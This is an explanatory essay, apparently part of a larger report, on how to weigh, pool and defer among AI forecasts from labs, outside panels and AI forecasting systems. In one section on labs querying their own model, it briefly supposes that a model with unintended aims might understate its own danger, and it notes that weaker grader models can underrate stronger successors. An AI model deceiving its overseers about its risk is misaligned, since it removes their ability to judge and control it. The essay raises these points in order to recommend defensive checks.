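Adjusting a forecast for past errors can also fail when the trend changes or the forecasters correct themselves. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, but a panel expects it to double every six. Over a year, the panel predicts a fourfold increase and the actual increase is eightfold, so an analyst decides to double the panel's next forecast. By then the panel has noticed its mistake and predicts an eightfold increase, which the analyst turns into sixteenfold. If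 the trend continues, the analyst's forecast is twice the actual increase. If progress slows to a doubling every six months, the analyst's forecast is four times the actual increase and the panel's is twice.

The bias of Metaculus forecasters seems to have changed direction after ChatGPT's release. Spiro found that they overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by an average of 25 percentage points before the release and underestimated it by 8 points afterwards. An analyst who subtracted the earlier 25 points from the later forecasts would have made them 33 points too low on average. These averages come from only 16 questions before the release and 8 after, so part of the change may be chance, but an analyst at the time would have had no better evidence.

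A partial correction does less harm. If the measured bias has a standard error of s, and such biases are typically of size τ, a standard rule is to apply only the fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of the correction. On the technology questions, if single errors had a standard deviation of 0.35, s would be 0.35/√16, or about 0.09. With τ at 0.1, the rule would apply a little over half of the correction, or 14 points. The later forecasts would then have been 22 points too low instead of 33. That is still much worse than making no correction, because the rule accounts for the small sample but not for a change in the world.

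A better safeguard is to estimate the correction from the older half of the record and test it on the newer half. If it makes the newer forecasts worse, the analyst should drop it. Either way, the analyst should report both the uncorrected and corrected numbers, so that readers can disregard a correction they don't believe.

### AI forecasters as a new source

Alexander asked two commercial AI forecasters for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system returned 7% and Preseen's returned 8.8%, while a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%. FutureSearch's forecast took five minutes and cost $8, which seems cheap, and a lab or regulator could collect dozens of such forecasts a day.

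They are also accurate, at least on questions that resolve within months. Wilson reports the scores of a team of the ten best AI systems against ten professional forecasters on Metaculus, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the professionals won. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

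This record also shows that correcting forecasts for past bias can make them worse. The AI team's scores averaged about −14.5 over the first four seasons and showed no clear improvement, but anyone who had marked AI forecasts down on that basis would have been badly wrong in the fifth. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville reports that by 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first.

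Much less is known about how well these systems forecast long-range or very unusual questions. When Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, the two systems gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. Alexander suspected that the question was unlike any they had been shown to forecast well, and he still hoped for a treaty.

### Different models, similar mistakes

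Agreement between two AI forecasters is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones, because most of these systems use the same few language models and search the same web. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. At that correlation, the three models together are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters.

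Some of that correlation comes from the shared luck described above. The human crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.084, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. If we treat all of the crowd's error as unavoidable luck and subtract it from the models' errors, the correlation falls to about 0.5, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. These models were also older and had no access to news, so current systems with web search may differ.

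The pattern is similar on exam questions, which avoid the problem of luck because they have right answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random guessing would produce. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

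*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but it was often outvoted.

As with people, the remedy is to look for a forecaster that makes different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every allowed way of dividing five forecasts among five models, on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out of the best team worsened the score by 1.7 points. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro worsened it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions.

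Adding systems indiscriminately makes a pooled forecast worse. When Wilson pooled all 274 AI systems in the summer tournament, the pool's score against the professionals fell from −0.26 to −12.08, presumably because many of the extra systems were weak as well as similar.

Adding AI forecasts to human ones can still improve accuracy. Alur and colleagues' system was slightly less accurate than prediction markets, but the average of its forecasts and the markets' was more accurate than the markets alone, which couldn't have happened if the system had only copied market prices. But AI systems learn from what people write. Spiro found that three AI models' biases across five subjects closely matched those in human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release. Five subjects are too few to prove much, but an analyst shouldn't assume that an AI forecast is an independent check on a human panel, especially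 if the AI can find the panel's forecast online.

For example, the 6% figure on the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of catastrophic risks is the median of forecasts from four models made by two companies. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between their errors, the four models provide as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters, so their agreement adds little to a single model's forecast.

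### When a lab asks its own model

A lab can show its own model confidential test results that no outside forecaster may see. The model's forecast could then reflect those results, and the lab could publish the probability without revealing them. This would be useful if outsiders had reason to trust the probability.

A forecast from the lab's own model calls for caution. The lab chose how to train the model, and the training may include the lab's own account of how safe its systems are. Employees may also use the model to research and draft their own estimates. In that case, a staff survey and the model's forecast are partly the same source, and the lab shouldn't present one as confirming the other. If asked how dangerous it is, a model with aims its developers didn't intend might also have a reason to give a low answer.

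Labs also use models to grade other models' work, and shared errors can distort the results. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key. The resulting scores overestimated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with the grader counted as correct. Stronger models scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the grader had made a mistake. A lab that uses its current model to grade a more capable successor could therefore underestimate the successor, which is more dangerous than overestimating it when the test is for a hazardous skill.

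A lab can check for some of these faults easily. It can give the same documents to a rival company's model, if confidentiality allows, and compare the answers. It can run its own model with and without the staff estimate in the prompt to see how much the model copies. It can also score the model's past forecasts about the lab's own products separately from those about competitors' products, to measure any systematic bias in the lab's favor. Until someone has done these checks, the forecast belongs with the lab's other in-house estimates, even if the same model appears on an outside dashboard.

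## Calculating a combined estimate

Suppose a lab puts the chance of some event at 60% and an outside panel puts it at 15%. Both have answered the same question, and an analyst has corrected each number for any bias found in past forecasts. The simplest way to combine the numbers is a weighted average, which is the lab's number times a weight w plus the panel's number times 1 − w. Equal weights give 37.5%, and a weight of 0.7 on the lab gives 46.5%.

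### The weight with the smallest expected error

In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using each set's past errors to choose the weights. They found that the combined forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either original set.

Their method needs the typical size of the in-house errors (σI), the typical size of the outside errors (σE) and the error correlation ρ, which the previous section explained how to estimate. If neither source tends to miss in a particular direction, the expected squared error of the weighted average is:

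w²σI² + (1 − w)²σE² + 2w(1 − w)ρσIσE

The best weight is where the slope of this expression is zero:

2wσI² − 2(1 − w)σE² + 2(1 − 2w)ρσIσE = 0

Solving for w gives the in-house weight:

w = (σE² − ρσIσE) / (σI² + σE² − 2ρσIσE)

Only ρ and the ratio of the two error sizes affect the answer. The track records covered earlier don't show which side is more accurate, so suppose, for illustration, that the panel's errors are typically one and a half times as large as the lab's (σI = 1 and σE = 1.5). Using the lab's estimate alone would then give an expected squared error of 1.

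| ρ | In-house weight | Outside weight | Squared error with these weights | Squared error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

When the errors are unrelated, adding the panel's forecast cuts the squared error by almost a third. When the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, adding the forecast cuts the squared error by only 4%, and an equal-weighted average is worse than ignoring the panel.

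At ρ = 0.8, the panel's weight is negative, and the combined estimate is 71%, higher than either source's estimate. With these error sizes and this correlation, when the lab's estimate is off by 10 points, the panel's is off by an average of 12 points in the same direction. If both are too low, the panel's is usually the lower of the two. A panel estimate below the lab's is therefore a sign that both are too low, so the formula raises the combined estimate above the lab's.

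Nobody should act on that 71% if ρ is a guess. If ρ is 0.8, the negative weight makes the squared error 5% lower than the lab's alone. If ρ is 0.5, the same weight makes it 21% higher, and if ρ is zero, 65% higher. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that a weight turns negative when ρ exceeds the smaller error size divided by the larger, which here is 0.67. Someone who guesses that ρ is "between 0.5 and 0.8" therefore doesn't know whether the panel's weight should be positive or negative. A sensible precaution is to keep both weights between 0 and 1.

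The inputs also have to either all include luck or all exclude it. Brier scores include the unavoidable luck described in the previous section. Suppose luck adds 0.15 to both Brier scores, and the sources' own mistakes, which are unrelated, add 0.01 for the lab and 0.0225 for the panel. The Brier scores are then 0.16 and 0.1725, and the raw errors have a correlation of 0.90. With these inputs, the formula gives the lab a weight of 0.69, the same as it would without luck, because luck adds the same amount to the squared error whatever the weights. But an analyst who uses the raw Brier scores with a ρ of zero, which excludes luck from the correlation but not from the scores, gets 0.52.

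### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Plain averages often do better than averages with carefully calculated weights. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, and *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces it through decades of studies. In the M4 competition, which tested forecasting methods on many kinds of data, a simple equal-weighted combination came third on yearly data.

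Alur and colleagues found a similar problem with AI forecasters. They had a language model evaluate several forecasts and give a final number. That number was substantially less accurate than the plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. A model did better when they told it to identify the facts on which the forecasts disagreed and search for more information about them.

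The usual explanation is that the best weights are unknown and estimating them introduces errors. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports this with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies.

Ten scored questions are far too few to estimate the weights well. Suppose the panel's errors are 1.5 times as large as the lab's, the two are unrelated, and both follow a normal distribution. The right in-house weight is then 0.69, but an analyst who estimates the error sizes from ten questions will get a weight between 0.43 and 0.87 nine times in ten. Estimating the correlation ρ as well makes the weight even less certain. If the true ρ is 0.5, ten questions measure it with a standard error of about 0.24. Even if the analyst knows the error sizes exactly, an estimate of ρ that is one standard error too low gives the lab a weight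 of 0.75, and one that is one standard error too high gives it 1.11.

Claeskens and colleagues add that estimated weights can make the combination biased even when neither forecast is, because the analyst usually calculates the weights from the same data as the forecasts. The combination may then be less accurate than one of the forecasts in it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that variation in the underlying forecasts can easily swamp the differences due to weights, so a short record won't reveal whether the combination is less accurate.

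Weights also go out of date. Wang and colleagues note that sudden changes tend to harm elaborate weighting schemes more than plain averages. The release of ChatGPT may have been such a change for AI forecasts.

With ten scored questions or fewer, an analyst should start from equal weights and leave the measured ρ out of the calculation. Bates and Granger themselves suggested ignoring correlations when they are poorly measured, and Smith and Wallis reached the same conclusion. The analyst should still group sources that rely on the same evidence and give each group the same weight.

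If the analyst has a good reason to trust one source more, such as its access to an unreleased model, they can move part of the way from 0.5 to the calculated 0.69. Halfway is about 0.6.

Equal weights can also be a mistake because, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) point out, they treat the forecasts as interchangeable, and sometimes one source is plainly worse. If the errors are uncorrelated, an equal-weighted average beats the better source alone only when the worse source's errors are less than 1.73 times as large. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3 times. Above these limits, leaving the worse source out is better than giving it half the weight.

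### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

*Pooling* means merging several probabilities into one by a fixed formula. The weighted average used so far is *linear pooling*. The main alternative is to average the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The log-odds of 60% are 0.41 and those of 15% are −1.73. Their average is −0.66, which converts back to a probability of 34%.

| In-house weight | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling |
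|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 34% |
| 0.7 | 46.5% | 44% |

Linear pooling is the right rule if one source is correct and nobody knows which, as the LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues. Suppose the lab's 60% assumes that a new training method will keep working, the panel's 15% assumes that it will stall, and each assumption has a 50% chance of being true. Weighting each estimate by the probability of its assumption gives an overall chance of 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 15% = 37.5%.

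Log-odds pooling suits sources that have each weighed some evidence and are well calibrated. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives the example of one expert who says 0.1% and another who says 50%. Linear pooling gives about 25% and log-odds pooling about 3%. If the first expert is calibrated, 3% is more sensible, because only strong evidence could justify a number as low as 0.1%, whereas the second expert may know nothing. But if the first expert is overconfident, log-odds pooling lets a careless answer outweigh a reasonable one.

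Log-odds pooling also gives the same answer whether the estimates are updated on new evidence before or after they are pooled. Suppose a test result doubles both the lab's and the panel's odds. The lab moves from 60% to 75% and the panel from 15% to 26%, and pooling their new log-odds gives 51%. Doubling the odds of the original pooled estimate of 34% also gives 51%. With linear pooling, updating first gives 51% and pooling first gives 55%.

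On the other hand, log-odds pooling can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In the LessWrong post's example, three experts forecast three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Linear pooling gives each outcome a third, so the total is 100%.

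Neyman and Roughgarden cite studies in which log-odds pooling performed very well on real forecasts. Commenters on the LessWrong post reported that it beat linear pooling on Metaculus questions. That evidence comes from crowds of individuals answering yes-or-no questions, so it may not apply to combining a lab's estimate with a panel's.

For this lab and panel, the choice of rule changes the combined estimate by about three percentage points, while moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 changes it by nine or ten. The rule matters much more when one of the probabilities is close to zero, as with estimates of human extinction, which a later section covers.

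### When to push the result away from 50%

*Extremizing* means moving a pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%, for instance by squaring its odds. It can correct for forecasters' hedging, as the previous section showed with language models. It can also compensate when forecasters have different evidence, because averaging their probabilities doesn't add that evidence together.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example with coins. A basket holds a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3, because that coin was twice as likely to land heads. Two forecasters both report 2/3.

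If they watched the same flip, the right combined answer is still 2/3. If each watched a different flip, the coin has come up heads twice, so the odds are 4:1 and the right answer is 4/5. Either average gives 2/3 in both cases. Squaring the odds gives the right answer only if the flips were separate, and no one can tell from the forecasts alone whether they were.

Shared evidence removes the case for extremizing. A lab and a panel that have both studied METR's measurements share most of their evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) advises heavy extremizing for forecasts from widely different sources and little for forecasts from people who work closely together. In the 2014 version of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää and colleagues observe that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing,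 because the members have already used most of each other's information.

Random errors can also pull averages towards 50%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 2% can err upwards by 20 points but downwards by only two, so random errors raise the average. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that medians don't have this problem, and that averages of log-odds arguably don't either. An analyst who has pooled log-odds therefore shouldn't extremize to correct for this.

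Even when sources have separate evidence, it may be better to move their average away from the *prior*, the estimate people would make before seeing any evidence, than away from 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) recommend this in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* and prove that it improves the worst-case result when each extra source adds less than the one before. With two sources, a plain average guarantees 71% of the improvement over the prior that someone with both sources' evidence could achieve, and moving the average away from the prior raises the guarantee to 76%.

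The choice of starting point can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose the correction multiplies the pooled estimate's distance from the starting point, measured in log-odds, by 1.5. With a starting point of 50%, the pooled estimate of 34% falls to 27%. If the lab and the panel would both have said 10% before seeing any evidence, the starting point is 10%, and the same correction raises the estimate to 53%. It is safer not to extremize unless the analyst knows the prior and has good reason to think that the lab and the panel have separate evidence.

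### Pooling dates year by year

Many AI forecasts give a date instead of a probability, and it is tempting to average the dates. If a lab's median is 2030 and a panel's is 2060, that gives 2045. A better method is to write down each source's probability that the event will have happened by the end of each of several years, and pool the probabilities for each year separately. In this invented example, both sources have equal weight:

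| By the end of | Lab | Panel | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 9% |
| 2030 | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 19% |
| 2035 | 75% | 15% | 45% | 42% |
| 2040 | 85% | 25% | 55% | 58% |
| 2050 | 90% | 40% | 65% | 71% |
| 2060 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 75% |

Under either rule, the pooled forecast reaches 50% in about 2037 or 2038. Averaging the medians gives a later date, 2045, because it doesn't account for how quickly each source's probability rises. An official who hears only "2045" may assume there are nearly two decades to prepare, even though the pooled chance of the event by 2030 is 19% or 27.5%, depending on the rule. If the panel's probability had levelled off at 45%, the panel would have no median date to average, but pooling the probabilities year by year would still work.

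The yearly figures should give the chance of the event by 2030, by 2035 and so on, not the chance in each separate year, because pooling the log-odds for separate years may produce chances that don't add up to 100%, as in the example with three outcomes.

Some statisticians recommend averaging *quantiles*, which here are the dates by which each source gives, for example, a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of the event. Wang and colleagues explain that linear pooling spreads a forecast out when the sources disagree, so the result can be underconfident even if every source is well calibrated. Averaging quantiles avoids that extra spread. It is reasonable when the sources share a view of the world and differ by small errors, as economists might about next year's inflation. But if a lab expects an event between 2028 and 2032 and a panel expects it between 2055 and 2065, averaging their quantiles would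 put most of the probability in the 2040s, when neither expects it to happen.

### The weights Epoch AI used in 2023

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of when transformative or general AI would arrive, and eight of its staff rated how much they trusted each. The weights below are the averages of those ratings, so they reflect the staff's opinions rather than a calculation from past errors, which would have been impossible for most of these forecasts.

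| Forecast | Average weight | Chance by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Biological anchors (computing power needed, judged from brains and evolution) | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors (past years of AI research as failed attempts) | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions (past changes in economic growth) | 0.16 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights (rate of important discoveries) | 0.03 | 8% | After 3000 |
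| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| **Judgements** | | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |

Epoch fitted a curve through the known dates and probabilities in each forecast, then pooled the curves year by year, using different rules for models and judgements. Because the models start from different assumptions, it treated each model's weight as roughly the chance that its assumptions were right, and took a weighted average of the probabilities (linear pooling). The judgements were people's overall views after considering many kinds of evidence, so it averaged their log-odds. The pooled models gave a 27% chance by 2050 and a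 median of 2089, while the pooled judgements gave 57% and 2045.

Averaging the models' median dates would have been a bad idea. The staff gave the insights model only 3% of the weight, but its median is after 3000, which would make the average at least 27 years later than if its median had been 2100.

The staff disagreed widely about the weights. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. The models' combined chance for 2050 is about 41% with the first person's weights and 16% with the second's. The judgements for 2050 all lie between 40% and 63%, so any set of positive weights would give a combined figure within that range. Epoch warned that the results for the models depended heavily on the weights and even more on the pooling method. It also warned that the forecasts defined advanced AI in slightly different ways, which changing the weights cannot correct.

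Publishing every person's weights was good practice because a single averaged date would have hidden the disagreement, and because a reader who trusts Metaculus more than Samotsvety can redo the calculation with different weights.

### A table instead of one answer

An analyst combining a lab's 60% with a panel's 15% can do the same by showing how the result depends on the inputs. Each cell below gives the linear pooling result first and the log-odds pooling result second. For simplicity, both rules use the same weights, which come from the Bates and Granger formula.

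| Whose errors are larger? | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's, by 1.5 times | 46% / 44% | 49% / 48% | 57% / 56% |
| Neither | 38% / 34% | 38% / 34% | 38% / 34% |
| The lab's, by 1.5 times | 29% / 25% | 26% / 23% | 18% / 17% |

The pooling rule changes the result by at most four points, and ρ changes it by at most 13. Changing which source is more accurate changes it by up to 39 points. An analyst should therefore spend most of their time on the two track records and very little on choosing a formula.

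The middle row is a reasonable default when the records are short, and anyone who needs a single number can choose one between 34% and 38%. The rest of the table matters only for some decisions. An official who would act on any chance above 10% doesn't need a more precise estimate, because every figure in the table is higher than that. For an official who would act only above 30%, the decision depends on whether the lab's errors are larger than the panel's.

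## Deciding when to defer

*Deference* means adopting another source's probability in place of one's own. Averaging the two is a mistake when the other source already has everything one could contribute. Suppose officials at a ministry guess, from what they have read in newspapers, that an event has a 60% chance. A panel whose members have read the same newspapers and a good deal else says 15%. Pooling the two numbers gives about 35%, but the officials should use 15% because they have nothing to add to the panel's forecast.

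Philosophers call the standard condition for it Reflection:

P(event | the source says x) = x

Deferring to a source means that if you learned it puts the chance at x, your own probability would become x. Most people treat a good weather forecast this way. Deferring makes sense only if the source is calibrated on that kind of question and has all the relevant evidence you have. For example, someone who can see rain through the window shouldn't adopt the forecaster's 10% chance of rain.

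### More evidence or better judgement

In 2004 the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for deferring. A *database expert* has evidence that you lack, like a colleague who went to the meeting you missed. An *analyst expert* is better at interpreting the evidence, like a chess grandmaster looking at the same board as you.

A lab's team is mostly a database expert, because it has private information. A superforecaster panel is mostly an analyst expert, because it is skilled at judging evidence, but that skill varies by subject, as superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of AI's test scores showed.

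Each side therefore has a reason to ask the other to defer. In 2007 another philosopher, Adam Elga, described how to defer to a source that judges well but lacks some of your evidence. You adopt the probability it would give if it had that evidence too. A lab that did this could rely on a panel's judgement without ignoring its own test results.

Reflection breaks down for a source that isn't sure it deserves deference. One popular repair is to adopt the probabilities the source would have if someone told it that it was the expert. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this repair allows you to "defer" to a source you know to be wrong. In the paper's example, the source always gives the true one of two possibilities a 20% chance, while you give each 50%.

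"Deference Done Better" defines deferring to a source as preferring to have any decision made with its opinions rather than your own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to expecting the source's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Deference can also be limited to certain questions. In the paper's example, you defer to the weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. An official might defer to a lab about what its next model can do, and to a panel of outside forecasters about how quickly hospitals will buy it.

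Deferring in this sense doesn't require believing the source's exact number. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a character named Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75% but still makes better decisions than you do.

Suppose a panel forecasts 20%, 70% and 90% equally often, and the events happen 20%, 65% and 95% of the time, respectively. An official who knows only the overall average would estimate 60% every time. If the official should act only when the chance is above 68%, they would never act. With the panel's forecasts, they would act on the 70% and 90% ones. Those events happen 80% of the time on average, so the official is better off using the panel even though its 70% is too high. At any other threshold, the panel's forecasts also do at least as well as the constant 60%. Once the record is long enough to reveal the error, the official can correct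 70% to 65% and do better still.

### The Federal Reserve and private forecasters

Economists have studied a similar question about the US central bank for decades. Before each meeting on interest rates, Federal Reserve staff forecast inflation and growth, and the bank keeps these forecasts secret for about five years. Private firms forecast the same quantities and sell the results. *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996; final version 2000) compared the staff's forecasts from 1965 to 1991 with three private sources, including the median forecast of about 50 banks, companies and consulting firms.

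They didn't ask who was more accurate overall. They asked whether a private forecaster who saw the staff's number could have used it to improve. Put in terms of labs and panels, the test is to fit this equation to past forecasts:

outcome − outside forecast = a + b × (in-house forecast − outside forecast) + error

Suppose the private forecast of inflation is 4% and the staff say 5%. If b is 0, the staff's number is no help and the best forecast is still 4%. If b is 0.5, the best forecast is the average, 4.5%. If b is 1, it is 5%, and the private forecast can be thrown away. (This leaves out the constant a, which was usually close to zero.)

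The slope b equals the in-house weight w in the Bates and Granger formula. If eI is the in-house error and eE is the outside error, each measured as the outcome minus the forecast, then the gap between the forecasts is eE − eI. The slope is therefore the covariance of eE with eE − eI, divided by the variance of eE − eI, which is the formula for w.

A lab with enough scored forecasts could therefore read the right weight off a simple regression, without estimating the error sizes and correlation separately.

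For forecasts beyond the current quarter, Romer and Romer mostly found slopes between 1 and 1.5 on the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. Someone with both forecasts should have used the staff's and ignored the private one. This is among the strongest evidence found for deferring to an in-house source.

The Federal Reserve staff's advantage over outside forecasters shrank after 1991. D'Agostino and Whelan's *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* repeated the comparison for 1992 to 2001. The staff were still more accurate about inflation, but only over a very short horizon, and they had no advantage in forecasting output. Both groups also did much worse than before relative to naive benchmarks. Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan's *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?* (2023) also found much weaker evidence of an advantage in recent years. A Dallas Fed review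 of this research cites a comparison with many alternatives in which the staff's forecasts were close to the best available, though their lead on inflation was smaller and less steady. But someone who read the record up to 1991 and deferred completely to the staff for the next ten years would have given them too much weight.

Part of the Fed's advantage in forecasting inflation came from forecasting the effects of its own decisions, since its staff have a better idea than outsiders of where interest rates are heading. Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2025), in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, estimated how private forecasts would have compared if the forecasters had also known future policy. That knowledge accounts for roughly 25% of the gap in mean squared error, and private forecasts made with it would no longer be redundant.

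An AI lab is in a similar position. It knows when it will release its next model and how much computing power it will devote to that model, so it should have a large advantage over outside forecasters on questions about the next few months. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that this advantage shrinks quickly over longer horizons, and that an old forecasting record may overstate the current advantage.

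The comparison with the central bank is too favorable to labs in one respect, because no lab has a forecasting record like the bank's. The bank forecast the same quantities several times a year for decades and eventually published the forecasts, so anyone could score them.

### Intelligence reports and a classified market

Intelligence agencies have the strongest claim to private information. In *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) defend their study comparing US intelligence reports with a prediction market on a classified network. Only people inside the agencies could trade, and they traded for points.

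Stastny and Lehner took 99 forecasts from 41 consensus reports by respected analysts and put them to a prediction market as questions. The reports used phrases such as "fair chance" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and wrote down the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities missed the outcome (0 or 1) by 0.30, and the probabilities implied by the reports missed by 0.42.

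The market's newer information doesn't seem to explain its lead, even though its questions opened between two weeks and eight months after the reports came out. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for later events, the average miss fell only to 0.39, and the market's lead was no larger on the questions with the longest delays.

The psychologist David Mandel objected that the readers had first given their own forecasts and probably couldn't put them aside. Across all the questions, their own forecasts and their readings of the reports correlated at 0.52. If the readings were mostly the readers' own opinions, the study had compared the market with five individuals and provided little evidence about the reports.

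Lehner and Stastny replied that some correlation between readers' personal forecasts and their interpretations is inevitable. If you forecast Toronto's temperature for each month and then copy out a website's forecast, the two lists will agree closely because everyone knows that summer is warmer than winter. They therefore compared each reader's interpretations with *other* readers' personal forecasts, where bias can't be the cause. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when both came from the same reader. By squaring the two correlations and subtracting, they roughly estimated that about 12% of the variation in interpretations came from the readers' own views.

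That answers the objection about correlation fairly well. But Mandel also observed that the readers' own forecasts, made alone before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's, and this is harder to dismiss. It makes the study weak evidence that crowds beat individual analysts. The study is better evidence that verbal reports lose information, because on 22 of the 83 questions that had more than one reader, two people who read the same report inferred probabilities at least 50 points apart. A lab that rates a risk "very low" should expect readers to interpret the rating just as differently, so nobody can sensibly defer to it.

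Both sides of that comparison had access to classified information. But in 2013–14 the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study, put some of the same questions to volunteers with no security clearance. Their combined forecast beat the classified market by roughly 30%.

The winning forecast used a statistical formula to pool several dozen superforecasters with thousands of ordinary volunteers, while the analysts' forecast was a market price. The result therefore doesn't prove that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts, though people often cite it as proof. Nobody knows how the analysts would have done with the same formula. They also chose which questions to trade on and may not have been specialists in them. Still, the analysts' secret information didn't make up for whatever the outsiders did better, and a lab shouldn't assume that its own would.

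### Companies that let their staff bet

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013 draft; published 2015) studied prediction markets that Google, Ford and a large basic materials company set up for their own employees.

Google let all its staff trade on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. The prizes totaled only about $10,000 a quarter. Ford limited trading to departments with relevant knowledge and asked about weekly car sales and the appeal of new features. A materials company invited 58 employees to forecast economic figures, commodity prices and political events, and 57 took part.

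| Company | Forecasts of | Market compared with | Reduction in squared error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly sales of six models | The company's official forecaster | 26% | 0.104 |
| Google | Demand for its products | Ranges that product managers set | 27% | 0.00004 |
| Materials company | Economic figures (several ranges) | Ranges that an expert set | 8% | 0.002 |
| Materials company | Economic figures (above or below a level) | Levels that an expert set | 9% | 0.002 |

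Only Ford's experts made formal forecasts. At the other two companies, an expert either divided the possible outcomes into ranges that seemed equally likely or picked a level that the result seemed equally likely to fall above or below, and may not have spent long on it. Ford provides the fairest comparison, but its result could be due to chance, since it covers 78 forecasts over 13 weeks.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz also estimated how much weight each forecast should get. At Ford, the weights were 0.67 for the market and 0.38 for the official forecaster, so the company would have done best to use both. At Google, they were 1.12 for the market and −0.38 for the product managers' ranges, which means the ranges were redundant once the market forecast was available. Greater accuracy therefore isn't enough to justify deferring to a forecast. Ford's market outperformed the official forecaster by about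 as much as Google's outperformed the product managers, but only Google had a good case for ignoring the less accurate forecast.

Google's staff were optimistic mainly about their own work. Contracts on projects finishing on time were priced about 24 percentage points too high, while contracts on demand for Google's products showed no clear bias. Staff were, if anything, too pessimistic about outside news. People working on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success, and they earned lower returns than other traders. Experienced engineers at headquarters who weren't on the project made money by betting against this optimism. Ford's staff also overestimated how much customers would like new features.

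These biases can fade. In Google's markets and Ford's sales markets, they had disappeared by the end of the period studied, according to the published paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). Traders learned from experience, and those who kept losing tended to stop trading. Neither can happen in a staff survey that a lab runs once before a release, because nobody finds out who was wrong until the survey is over.

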